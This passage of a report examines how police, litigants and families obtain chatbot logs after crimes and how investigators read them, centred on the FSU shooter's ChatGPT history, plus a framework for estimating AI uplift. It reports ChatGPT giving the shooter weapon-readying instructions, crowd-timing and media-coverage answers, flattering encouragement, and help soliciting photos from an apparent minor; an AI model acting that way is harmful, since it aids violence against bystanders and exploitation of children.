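One compromise is to delete most chats quickly and keep the dangerous-looking ones, as Anthropic does. What survives then depends on what the classifier catches. Anthropic's two-year period covers the chat or session that its systems flagged, so harmless-looking questions from the same user can disappear, even if they advanced a plan. A provider could instead keep the whole account after a serious flag or a ban, such as OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack. This would preserve much more of the planning, but users whom the classifier flags wrongly would lose privacy, and so perhaps would people who describe violent thoughts because they want help with them.

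Police can also ask a provider to preserve one account's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it preserves the data for up to 90 days and will extend this by another 90. Preserving one account's data is far less intrusive than keeping everyone's chats, but police have to know which account to name, and the provider can preserve only data that hasn't already been deleted.

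Keeping a hash of each message would protect privacy better than keeping the text. If police later found a copy of the chat on a phone, they could check it against the provider's hashes to confirm that nobody had edited it, but they couldn't recover missing text from a hash. Safety scores have a similar limit. After Anthropic deletes a flagged chat at two years, the score can show that a classifier flagged it, but not what the user asked or whether Claude gave a usable answer.

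A written summary would contain more information, but some of it would be private. Summaries can also leave out what matters most, as the police documents left out ChatGPT's advice to Schaefer.

### An attack planned eight months earlier

Suppose someone uses a chatbot on March 1 and again on October 25 to ask about an attack, then carries it out on November 1. Police identify the account and send a preservation request on November 3. The table shows whether the provider would still have the text of each chat. The last two rows describe hypothetical designs.

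| Arrangement | March 1 chat | October 25 chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, user deletes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini, default 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini, user has chosen 3 months | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT or Claude, user deletes each chat the same day | No | Probably |
| The same on Claude, but a classifier flagged the March chat | Yes | Probably |
| Gemini temporary chats | No | No |
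| Business customer with zero retention | No | No |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models | No | Yes |
| Provider keeps only hashes or scores | No | No |
| Provider keeps every deleted chat for 12 months | Yes | Yes |

If the provider is OpenAI, the request would preserve the surviving text until February 1, or until early May with the extension. An earlier request wouldn't necessarily have saved the March chat. If police had become suspicious and had the account preserved on March 3, the initial period and the extension would both have ended by August 30, two months before the attack. Police would have needed to get a warrant by then.

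Only the 12-month rule would let investigators recover the March chat from a user who deletes everything and never triggers a flag. In effect, it would make the 2025 order permanent. It would still miss anyone careful enough to run a model on their own computer. Providers would have to keep everybody's deleted conversations to get extra evidence from people who delete their chats but don't run their own model. Keeping whole accounts after a serious flag and using fast preservation requests would miss some planners but expose far fewer people.

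## Who can obtain the conversations after a crime?

The law gives police, a victim's lawyer and a dead user's parents different ways to obtain the same chat log. In the United States, the rules for police also depend on whether they want the device, the account details or the text of the chats.

### Searching the device

If the owner of a phone consents to a search, as Schaefer did, police need no court order. The consent has to be voluntary, and the owner can limit or withdraw it. If the owner refuses, police generally need a search warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that this applies even to a phone taken during an arrest. To get a warrant, police have to show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the phone contains evidence of a crime.

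A warrant to search a phone has to describe what police may look for, and one that lists only texts and call records may not cover a chatbot app. Even with a warrant, police may still need the passcode to open the phone. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and courts disagree about whether it allows a suspect to refuse to reveal the passcode.

### Demanding data from the provider

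The main US statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic messages may disclose them. Police can make three kinds of demand under it:

- A **subpoena** usually needs no judge's approval. The records only have to be relevant to the investigation. It gets basic account data, such as the user's name, payment details and login times.
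- A **court order** under section 2703(d) needs specific facts that give a judge reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. It gets more detailed records of account activity, but not the chats.
- A **search warrant** needs probable cause, and it gets the user's messages and the AI's replies.

The Act's wording would let police get some stored messages with less than a warrant. But a federal appeals court held in 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the Constitution protects the contents of emails, and large providers now generally insist on a warrant for content. OpenAI's policy on government requests does too, and it also requires police to identify the account unambiguously and state the period they want.

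In 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, obtained a warrant for an account it could identify only by its prompts. A man suspected of running child abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts, including a harmless one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over data on whoever had written the prompts. Agents identified the man from other things he had told them, so the case is poor evidence of how useful such warrants are.

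That warrant concerned one user. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, asked how OpenAI would respond to a "reverse prompt warrant" that matched many people's accounts. Probably very few people have typed that exact question about Sherlock Holmes, but a warrant for everyone who asked how to get blood out of a carpet would expose many innocent users.

A provider may, but does not have to, disclose chats without a legal order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI asks police to explain why they have no time to get an order and how the data would avert the danger. After a crime, police often cannot explain how the data would avert danger, because the harm has already happened. They could still do so if a victim is missing or an accomplice is at large.

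OpenAI normally tells the user before it discloses anything to a government, unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. It may also tell the user about a request to preserve data. A suspect who gets either notice might wipe a phone that police haven't found yet, so investigators have a good reason to ask a court for a nondisclosure order first.

### How often governments ask

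The table shows requests from governments, according to OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026, and Anthropic's reports for both halves of 2025.

| Provider and period | Account data | Chat content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
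| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Demands to OpenAI for chat content rose elevenfold in 18 months. Over the same period, ChatGPT gained users and police learned that they could ask for chats. The counts also don't separate cases where the AI helped from cases where a detective only wanted evidence of motive, so the increase can't be read as growth in AI-assisted crime.

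OpenAI disclosed data in response to most ordinary requests in late 2025, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. The Washington Post's figure of "more than 80 accounts" for that period covers only chat content. OpenAI also disclosed account data for 307 accounts. Anthropic complied with both demands for content, which covered eight accounts, and with seven of the 20 demands for account data. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts.

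These figures exclude US national security requests, which the companies are allowed to report only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

### Police in other countries

Foreign police can send a legal order from their own country to OpenAI's US company. The company may accept the order if it would bind a company in that country and if complying is consistent with US law. Otherwise, the police normally have to use a treaty, under which their government asks the US government to obtain a US order. This can take months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send some orders directly to American providers.

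OpenAI's Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires a judge's order under Irish law to release conversations, and police in other countries generally have to go through the Irish authorities. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, but a chatbot doesn't clearly fit either description.

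The Vancouver lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that a police officer in Canada can require a company to preserve data without going to a judge. The officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to think that the data will help the investigation. To read the data, police usually need a production order from a judge or justice. To get one, they must have reasonable grounds to believe, not just suspect, that an offence has occurred and that the data will be evidence of it.

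Lee thinks there is a strong argument that the Canadian Charter of Rights protects chatbot conversations from unreasonable searches, because the Supreme Court of Canada has already found privacy interests in text messages and IP addresses. She knows of no appeal court that has decided the point. If police obtained the chats without proper authority, the defence could ask the judge to exclude them. The defence couldn't rely on the rule that prosecutors must prove a confession was voluntary, because that rule covers statements to people in authority, such as police officers, and a chatbot isn't one.

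### Lawsuits and criminal defence

In a US civil case, each side can demand material from the other if it is relevant to a claim or defence and the burden of producing it is proportionate. People who sue may therefore have to hand over their own chats. In one of the 12 cases in the Washington Post's survey, a teenager, R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that a partner at Morgan & Morgan said the messages did not affect the outcome.

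A litigant can also send the provider a subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands issued by two courts in California, or issued elsewhere if a California court has adopted them. A name or phone number may not be enough to find the account, so the litigant should supply something like an email address. If the account belongs to the opposing party, OpenAI may object until the litigant has tried to get the chats from that party.

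Criminal defendants have a harder time obtaining other people's chats. They can't apply for search warrants, and courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring covered companies from giving message contents to defendants under a subpoena. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a defendant who believes someone else confessed to the crime in a chat may have to persuade prosecutors to get a warrant for evidence that would damage their own case.

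### When the user is dead

Families who have the dead person's unlocked phone may be able to read the conversations without going through the provider. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone.

Without the phone, an estate's access usually depends on state law about digital property. Most states have adopted a version of a model law under which an estate's administrator can get the contents of electronic communications only with the user's consent or a court order. Other digital property is easier to get. The model law's drafters were thinking about email, so it may be unclear whether a chat with an AI counts as an "electronic communication." If it does not, an estate may have a right to it by default.

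Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his delusions. He had posted videos of some of them online. When his mother's estate sued OpenAI that December, it complained that the company had refused to provide the full chats. The complaint argued that under OpenAI's terms the chats had belonged to Soelberg and then to his estate, which had asked for them without success.

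The estate's complaint is one side's account, and OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to give a user's private chats to the estate of the person he killed. Soelberg's own estate has a much stronger claim to them. But letting the provider alone decide whether to release chats is hard to defend, because the provider may become a defendant. In the Raine case, where the family already had the chats, OpenAI argued that the published excerpts needed more context and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

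Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit at the end of December. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it as largely a copy of the mother's case, but a judge let it proceed in April, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). A suit lets an estate demand the chats through discovery, but most bereaved families would presumably want to read them before deciding whether to sue.

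### The Tumbler Ridge order

Conversations can be used in a lawsuit without becoming public. Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. Their complaints and briefs quoted the ChatGPT conversations of the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI wanted the court to keep the quotations sealed.

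US courts start from a strong presumption that the public may read court papers, so a party that wants secrecy has to give specific, compelling reasons. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from another AI case in the same court, describes "vague boilerplate language" about possible harm as insufficient. The parties' agreement to keep the material confidential isn't enough either.

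On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI and Altman had not met this burden. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports her answers to their three main arguments.

OpenAI cited the continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police as a reason for sealing. Corley replied that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and that the province opposed it. This reply seems right, because police who feared that publication would taint a witness's memory could have told the court so, and OpenAI was in a poor position to guess their concerns.

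OpenAI also relied on British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties filed their motions. Her second point is less convincing than her first, because Van Rootselaar was dead and other people she had mentioned to ChatGPT may not have known about the dispute.

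OpenAI's remaining argument was that the Stored Communications Act prohibited disclosure. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding leaves open whether the Act applies, and another court could decide differently if it heard better arguments. The Act covers services that let people send messages and services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT users write to OpenAI's own system rather than to other people through it, which counts against coverage, but OpenAI does store and process users' text for them, which supports coverage.

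If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, providers lose a standard reason for refusing civil subpoenas, and defendants might be able to get other people's chats. The Act also wouldn't limit providers' voluntary disclosure of users' chats. Police would probably still need a warrant for content under the Fourth Amendment, but prosecutors could argue that users gave up their privacy by sharing their chats with a company.

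Corley also thought a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, mainly of tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. Some names also stay secret for safety reasons, according to Lee. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

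Documents describing the conversations became public on December 8, the release date Corley had set. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reported on a series of filings, and *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (Global News, 2026) described a 90-page complaint that details the chats.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the parties had seven days from the ruling to discuss redactions to the complete logs and 14 days, until December 17, to file their positions on what should stay sealed. The quotations released on December 8 are therefore a selection by the plaintiffs' lawyers, and readers can't yet check them against the rest of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT.

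### Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court even when they are relevant. Conversations with lawyers have this protection, as do many conversations with therapists, though with more exceptions. Altman has called for a similar privilege for conversations with an AI.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered in *United States v. Heppner* whether existing law protects conversations with an AI system. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work through possible defences once he knew he was under investigation. He later sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents on devices they had seized from his home.

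Rakoff held that lawyer-client privilege did not cover the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy said it might disclose users' data to the authorities, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

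Lawyers' own prompts get more protection. In *Concord Music Group*, a copyright suit against Anthropic, the court rejected the company's argument that the publishers' undisclosed prompts and outputs were not privileged. It cited an earlier ruling that prompts written by lawyers reveal their "mental impressions and opinions". So the law may protect a question if a lawyer types it into a chatbot, but not if the lawyer's client does. This difference is hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer.

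The main argument for a broad privilege is that people may otherwise stop asking for help, which is also an argument against long retention. But a therapist, unlike a chatbot, can lose a licence and has professional duties, which in many US states include acting on a serious threat to an identifiable person. A broad privilege would also hide the AI's replies along with the user's confessions, and investigators need the replies to judge the AI's contribution. Hiding them would benefit OpenAI as a defendant. Only users or their estates could waive the privilege, not the people they had harmed.

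A privilege for conversations with AI would let defendants keep their own damaging chats out of court, and they could still waive it when the chats helped them. But it would also prevent a defendant from using another person's chats as evidence when those chats contain a confession the defendant needs.

A narrow privilege is easier to defend. It could cover chats people use to prepare a defence after learning that they are being investigated or sued, with the usual exception for help in committing or hiding a crime. This would have protected much of what Heppner wrote, but not Schaefer's chat at 3:47 a.m., when nobody was investigating him, or the chats of anyone planning a shooting. For all other chats, users would be better served by a law that clearly requires police to get a warrant for the text and to name the account and period they want.

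## How is a long chat log read?

A warrant can give investigators more than a year of someone's chats at once, most of them unrelated to any crime. The log from the Florida State University (FSU) shooting is a good example because prosecutors have released thousands of messages, and people with opposing interests have published their own interpretations of them.

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee and wounded five or six other people, depending on the account. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. His trial has been delayed until June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. No jury has heard the chat log yet, and most of what the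 public knows about Ikner's movements comes from police, prosecutors and the victims' lawyers.

### The size of the log and where it came from

Ikner exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, according to prosecutors' records described in News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect’s ChatGPT messages* (2026). The log begins in March 2024, according to a Florida Phoenix review republished by Orlando Weekly. The total averages about 30 messages a day, or about 15 questions a day if it includes ChatGPT's replies. Reading every message at half a minute each would take more than 100 hours.

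Prosecutors have picked out a much smaller set. They listed more than 270 OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits in a filing dated July 31, 2025, according to WCTV's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. Michigan Public gives a figure of more than 200 messages. One conversation can contain dozens of messages, so dividing 270 by 13,000 doesn't show how much of the log matters.

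It isn't fully clear how police got the log. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified an account it believed was Ikner's and told police. The company did not tell the Florida Phoenix when it contacted them. Jack Campbell, the local state attorney, said in WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman* that investigators use warrants, subpoenas and other methods approved by judges, but he would not discuss the material in this case. News organisations then obtained the messages through public records requests. Florida law generally makes evidence public once prosecutors give it to the defence.

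The user uploaded photos of himself or his clothes several times a month, which helps to show that the log is Ikner's.

### Putting the messages on a clock

An investigator merges the log with all other timestamped evidence, such as purchases, searches, camera footage and phone locations, to see what the suspect did after each answer.

A receipt would often show when a suspect got a weapon, but Ikner took both guns from his stepmother, according to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a lawsuit by Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi. He uploaded photos of them to ChatGPT, which suggests that he already had access to them when he asked how they worked. If his web searches show that he had looked up the same thing before asking ChatGPT, he probably learned little from the reply.

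On the morning of the shooting, Ikner asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. At 9:27 he asked how many victims a shooting needs to get media coverage. He arrived at a campus parking garage around 11:00, according to Joshi's lawyers. His last request, at 11:54, was about making a shotgun ready to fire. *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (Caputo, 2026) puts the first shot at 11:57, and police shot Ikner about three minutes later. Investigators can check some of these times against the campus video and police body-camera footage described in WKMG's *Watch police open fire on accused FSU shooter* (2026).

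The published timelines don't all agree. Joshi's lawyers write that Ikner drove out of the garage at about 11:57, parked near the union and then asked ChatGPT about the shotgun. According to *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a lawsuit by Elizabeth Mall, who was injured in the shooting, he left the garage minutes after his last exchange with ChatGPT. The 11:54 message fits Mall's version better. But if he both left the garage and fired the first shot at 11:57, he had almost no time to drive and park. Some of these times must be rounded, or the clocks behind them must differ. An examiner would check how far off each camera's clock was before saying where Ikner was when he read the reply.

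News reports also differ on his last question. WTXL and WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) put the question about the union's busiest hours last, while WCTV and the Florida Phoenix place the shotgun request three minutes before the shooting. This may be because ChatGPT stores messages in separate conversations, so someone who reads one conversation at a time may see the messages out of order. Sorting all the messages by time avoids this.

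The Florida Attorney General's civil suit against OpenAI, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), contains a more serious discrepancy. It says ChatGPT explained the handgun to Ikner minutes before the attack. If the last request was about the shotgun, the state has either named the wrong weapon or moved an earlier exchange closer to the shooting. Both lawsuits by victims say the shotgun failed to fire and that Ikner went back to his car for the handgun.

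### Separating questions, answers and actions

News reports quote many of Ikner's questions, but readers also need ChatGPT's replies and what Ikner did next to judge ChatGPT's contribution. The table lists all three for some of the main exchanges, using the published accounts.

| Ikner asked about | ChatGPT's reply | Sign that he acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| The union's busiest hours | Named a lunchtime period and Friday evenings | The attack fell in the lunchtime period |
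| How many victims bring national coverage | Gave a number and other factors | His next question used the number |
| Making the shotgun ready | Gave detailed instructions | He allegedly tried to use it minutes later |
| How the handgun works | Explained it | He allegedly used it in the killings |
| Depression and suicide | Gave statistics, suggested a therapist, mentioned a crisis line | None made public |

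The match with the busiest hours is weak evidence, because Ikner was a student there and most people could guess that a student union is busy at lunch. The timing of the shotgun request is much better evidence, because he is unlikely to have asked how to ready the gun three minutes before the attack and then ignored the reply.

But the shotgun apparently hurt nobody, so the clearest sign that he relied on ChatGPT concerns a step that failed. The lawsuits don't explain why the gun didn't fire. A firearms examiner would need to check whether the instructions were right for that gun and whether he followed them.

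Refusals and warnings belong in the count too. ChatGPT stopped a sexual role-play and told Ikner that he couldn't legally date a 15-year-old. It also warned him that one combination of gun and ammunition was dangerous, but then mentioned a product that might make the combination possible. No published account describes ChatGPT refusing a question about guns or the campus on the day of the shooting.

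Even a simple count of warnings depends on what the reader includes. Joshi's lawyers found that ChatGPT gave its suicide-hotline response only twice. WCTV found that it mentioned the 988 crisis line at least once, and WKMG describes a suggestion to call a hotline that came without a number. A reader should define what counts as a warning before starting, and ideally have a second person count independently. It also helps to record how far into the conversation each warning came. Mall's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

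The share of the log that concerns violence is useful mostly as background. Ikner asked ChatGPT about homework, haircuts, clothes and weight loss almost daily. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything will probably also ask it about a crime, so his use of ChatGPT that morning doesn't show that he chose it specially for the attack. A chatbot can still contribute a lot to an attack when the share is small, because one reply can matter more than thousands of others. Investigators should report the share for the whole log and, separately, for the last day.

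### Reading a line in its exchange

The headline of IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* sounds as if ChatGPT suggested attacking children. PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reported more carefully that an attack can get more media attention "if children are involved". The reply quoted in Joshi's lawsuit uses those words in a list of things that affect news coverage, but it doesn't use the word "targeting". The full reply is still disturbing because ChatGPT was answering a question about how many victims it takes to get on the news. However, it described how the media behave and did not propose a target.

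Poor selection can also weaken the case against an AI. Florida's civil complaint quotes ChatGPT's reply about the union's busiest hours, but only the part about Friday evenings. It omits the part that matches the shooting, which happened on a Thursday at lunchtime.

The lawsuits even give different text for one reply. Both present ChatGPT's answer about how the country would react to a shooting as a quotation, and both versions begin the same way. Mall's then names television networks and social media platforms and ends with an offer to say more. Joshi's is much shorter and more general, and doesn't include the offer. Unless ChatGPT answered twice, at least one isn't an exact quotation. Florida's complaint cites Joshi's lawsuit for its quotations, although the state's prosecutors had already reviewed the log. An investigator should check the log itself, because one court filing can easily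 repeat another's mistake.

### Three readings of the replies

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors' initial review of the log, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Mazzei's *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect* reports that the messages suggested to Uthmeier that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice" to the gunman. He alleged that ChatGPT advised on the type of gun, the ammunition, whether a gun would be useful at short range, and when and where to find more people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*.

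The published exchanges support much of this list. The claim about the type of gun is less well supported, because Ikner seems to have asked about guns he could already get. ChatGPT did offer to recommend a firearm or ammunition if he explained what he planned to use it for, and any reply he gave could matter a great deal. Uthmeier also said that ChatGPT advised on a suitable time of day "for the shooting", but Ikner's question about the union's busiest hours didn't mention a shooting.

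The victims' lawyers emphasise that ChatGPT told Ikner how to make a weapon ready, and the 11:54 exchange is good evidence for that. Mall's lawyers go further and claim that Ikner couldn't have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. The log can't establish this, and when the shotgun failed, he allegedly carried on with the other gun.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions" with information widely available from public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Most of the published replies about guns and the campus are factual in tone, but that doesn't settle whether they helped the user. ChatGPT doesn't urge him to shoot anyone in any of the published excerpts.

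A chatbot can still encourage a user without giving him new facts. After explaining the shotgun, ChatGPT offered to tailor its answer to a different model. After describing the national reaction to a shooting at FSU, it offered to describe how students and faculty might feel. These offers invited Ikner to keep going, but someone who marks only the new facts in a log would skip them. Joshi's lawyers also point to months of friendly and flattering replies, which they say emboldened Ikner.

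The exchange about media coverage is the best evidence that a reply affected his thinking. ChatGPT gave him a number of victims, and about a minute later he asked about that many victims at FSU. ChatGPT replied that such a shooting would almost certainly get national coverage. If he wanted attention, as the lawsuits allege, this told him he would get it. His question about FSU shows that he took in the number, but it can't show that the reply made him more willing to attack. He had already asked about a shooting at FSU that morning, and the night before he had told ChatGPT that God had given up on him.

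### What could ChatGPT have known?

Joshi's lawyers say the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning to hurt people. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss one of the lawsuits, saying it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Anyone who reads the log now knows that a shooting followed, which affects how the earlier messages look. Nearly a year before the attack, Ikner asked whether Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, had been right. That question looks like a warning today, but he also asked about the Civil War, the Second World War and terrorists in a video game, and plenty of students ask about such things. WKMG wrote that his question about the country's reaction "appears to set off a plan", inferring a cause from the order of the messages.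 He had been asking about earlier school shootings a month before, and according to News4JAX, investigators were still examining a year after the attack whether he had planned it in advance.

Investigators can limit hindsight by reading the log from the beginning and writing down, at each message, what a reasonable person would have thought at that point. A better test would use reviewers who don't know the case. They could read Ikner's log up to the last morning, mixed in with logs from people who asked about shootings and hurt nobody. If the reviewers flagged many of the harmless users too, the earlier messages weren't much of a warning.

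A reader also has the whole log open, while ChatGPT usually works from the current conversation and whatever its memory feature has kept from earlier ones. In September 2024, Ikner told ChatGPT about an underage girl he was talking to online. The following March, when he asked about a "long-distance girlfriend", ChatGPT helped him write messages asking for intimate photos. The Florida Phoenix suggests that ChatGPT had either lost the information about the girl's age or treated the girlfriend as a different person. Some details carried over, however, because days before the shooting ChatGPT mentioned that he had recently become a Christian. To find out what information the model had, investigators would need the memories saved at the time and a record of where each conversation began and ended.

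The messages from the last morning need much less context to interpret. Within about two and a half hours, Ikner asked about a shooting at FSU, the number of victims, how to operate two guns and when the student union was busiest. If he asked all this in one conversation, the model had the whole sequence, and OpenAI's argument looks weak. If he opened a new chat for each question, the model may have had much less of it, although OpenAI could still have linked the chats through his account.

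### The Pirkkala stabbing

The 16-year-old in the school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, had reportedly worked on his manifesto and plan with a chatbot for months. That makes the chatbot's part sound larger than ChatGPT's in Florida. But too little of the record is public for outsiders to check whether the chatbot improved the plan, corrected the manifesto's grammar or refused most of what he asked.

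With the full log, an investigator could compare each draft of the manifesto and the plan with the chatbot's reply just before it. If a new step appeared in the plan right after the chatbot suggested it, and the boy then carried it out, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot contributed. The public description, "months of use", covers only how long he spent with the chatbot.

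## What would the attacker have done without the AI?

Even if the full log from Pirkkala showed that the boy took a step of his plan from the chatbot, he might have found the same step on a website the next day. Estimating the counterfactual uplift therefore means judging what would have happened without the chatbot. Expressing that judgment in numbers makes it easier to check.

### Two probabilities

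Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker causes a particular harm with the AI, and p₀ the chance that the same person causes it with the next-best source of help. The uplift is:

p₁ − p₀

If the attacker would succeed 5 percent of the time with a search engine and 6 percent with a chatbot, the uplift is one percentage point. Uplift can be negative, for example if the chatbot gives bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

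Disagreements about uplift are usually about p₀. An attacker without the AI could still use a search engine, a manual, a forum or a friend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with ordinary internet search for planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. But for someone who uses ChatGPT, the next-best source may be another company's chatbot. ChatGPT's own uplift could then be close to zero even if chatbots as a group make the attack much easier. OpenAI would presumably prefer the comparison with other chatbots, while a legislator thinking about the whole industry needs the comparison with no chatbot. Anyone who gives an estimate should state which comparison it uses.

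The chance of success also leaves out time, cost, scale and severity. An attacker who would have succeeded without the AI might need three days with it instead of three weeks, which gives other people less time to notice. Investigators can include severity by multiplying each chance by the number of people the attack would hurt if it succeeded. If the attacker has a 5 percent chance either way but would hurt two people without the AI and six with it, the expected number of victims rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even though p₁ − p₀ is zero.

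### How likely is it that the AI was necessary?

After a successful attack, people mostly want to know whether it would have failed without the AI. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the chance of this the probability of necessity. Under two assumptions, it is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

With success rates of 5 and 6 percent, this gives one sixth, or about 17 percent. Of 1,000 attackers like this one, 50 would succeed without the AI and 60 with it. If the AI never causes an attacker to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the 60 include the original 50, so ten of the 60 needed the AI.

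A few more invented examples show that uplift and necessity can point in different directions:

| Chance without the AI | Chance with the AI | Uplift | Chance that the AI was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1 point | 17% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 point | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 33% |

If a nearly impossible attack succeeds after a chatbot raised its chance of success by one percentage point, the chatbot was probably necessary. A chatbot that adds 30 points to an easy attack's chance of success probably wasn't necessary for any given success, though it would lead to many more successful attacks. A safety team deciding what to block should therefore focus mostly on uplift, while the necessity figure matters more in a dispute over a single attack. Because p₁ can't exceed 100 percent, if an attacker already had a 90 percent chance of success without the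 AI, the probability that they needed it is at most 10 percent.

The AI was "more likely than not" necessary only if the figure exceeds 50 percent, which means the AI must more than double the chance of success. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, although legal causation involves more than this number.

One assumption, exogeneity, is that people who used the AI would have had the same chance of success without it as people who didn't use it. This fails if, for example, mostly unskilled attackers turn to chatbots. The other, monotonicity, is that the AI never stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Chatbots can violate this because they sometimes give wrong instructions and may talk some people out of a plan. If exogeneity holds but monotonicity doesn't, the formula gives only a minimum. In the example with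 5 and 6 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent, because the 60 attackers who succeed with the AI might be entirely different people from the 50 who succeed without it.

### The Las Vegas Cybertruck

Matthew Livelsberger, 37, was a US Army special forces soldier (a Green Beret) who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) reports that he put his questions to ChatGPT the day before he rented a Tesla Cybertruck in Denver. On the drive to Las Vegas, he stopped to pour racing fuel into the truck. On January 1, 2025, outside the Trump hotel, he shot himself just before the truck blew up. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged. He left notes calling the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country.

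Nearly a week later, police showed reporters slides of Livelsberger's ChatGPT questions. He had asked about explosives and how to set them off, including with a gunshot, and where he could legally buy guns, fireworks and explosive material along his route, according to The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025). OpenAI described ChatGPT's replies only in general terms. The Associated Press reported that police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch. When the sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer", his department may not yet have known whether Livelsberger had looked up the same things with a search engine.

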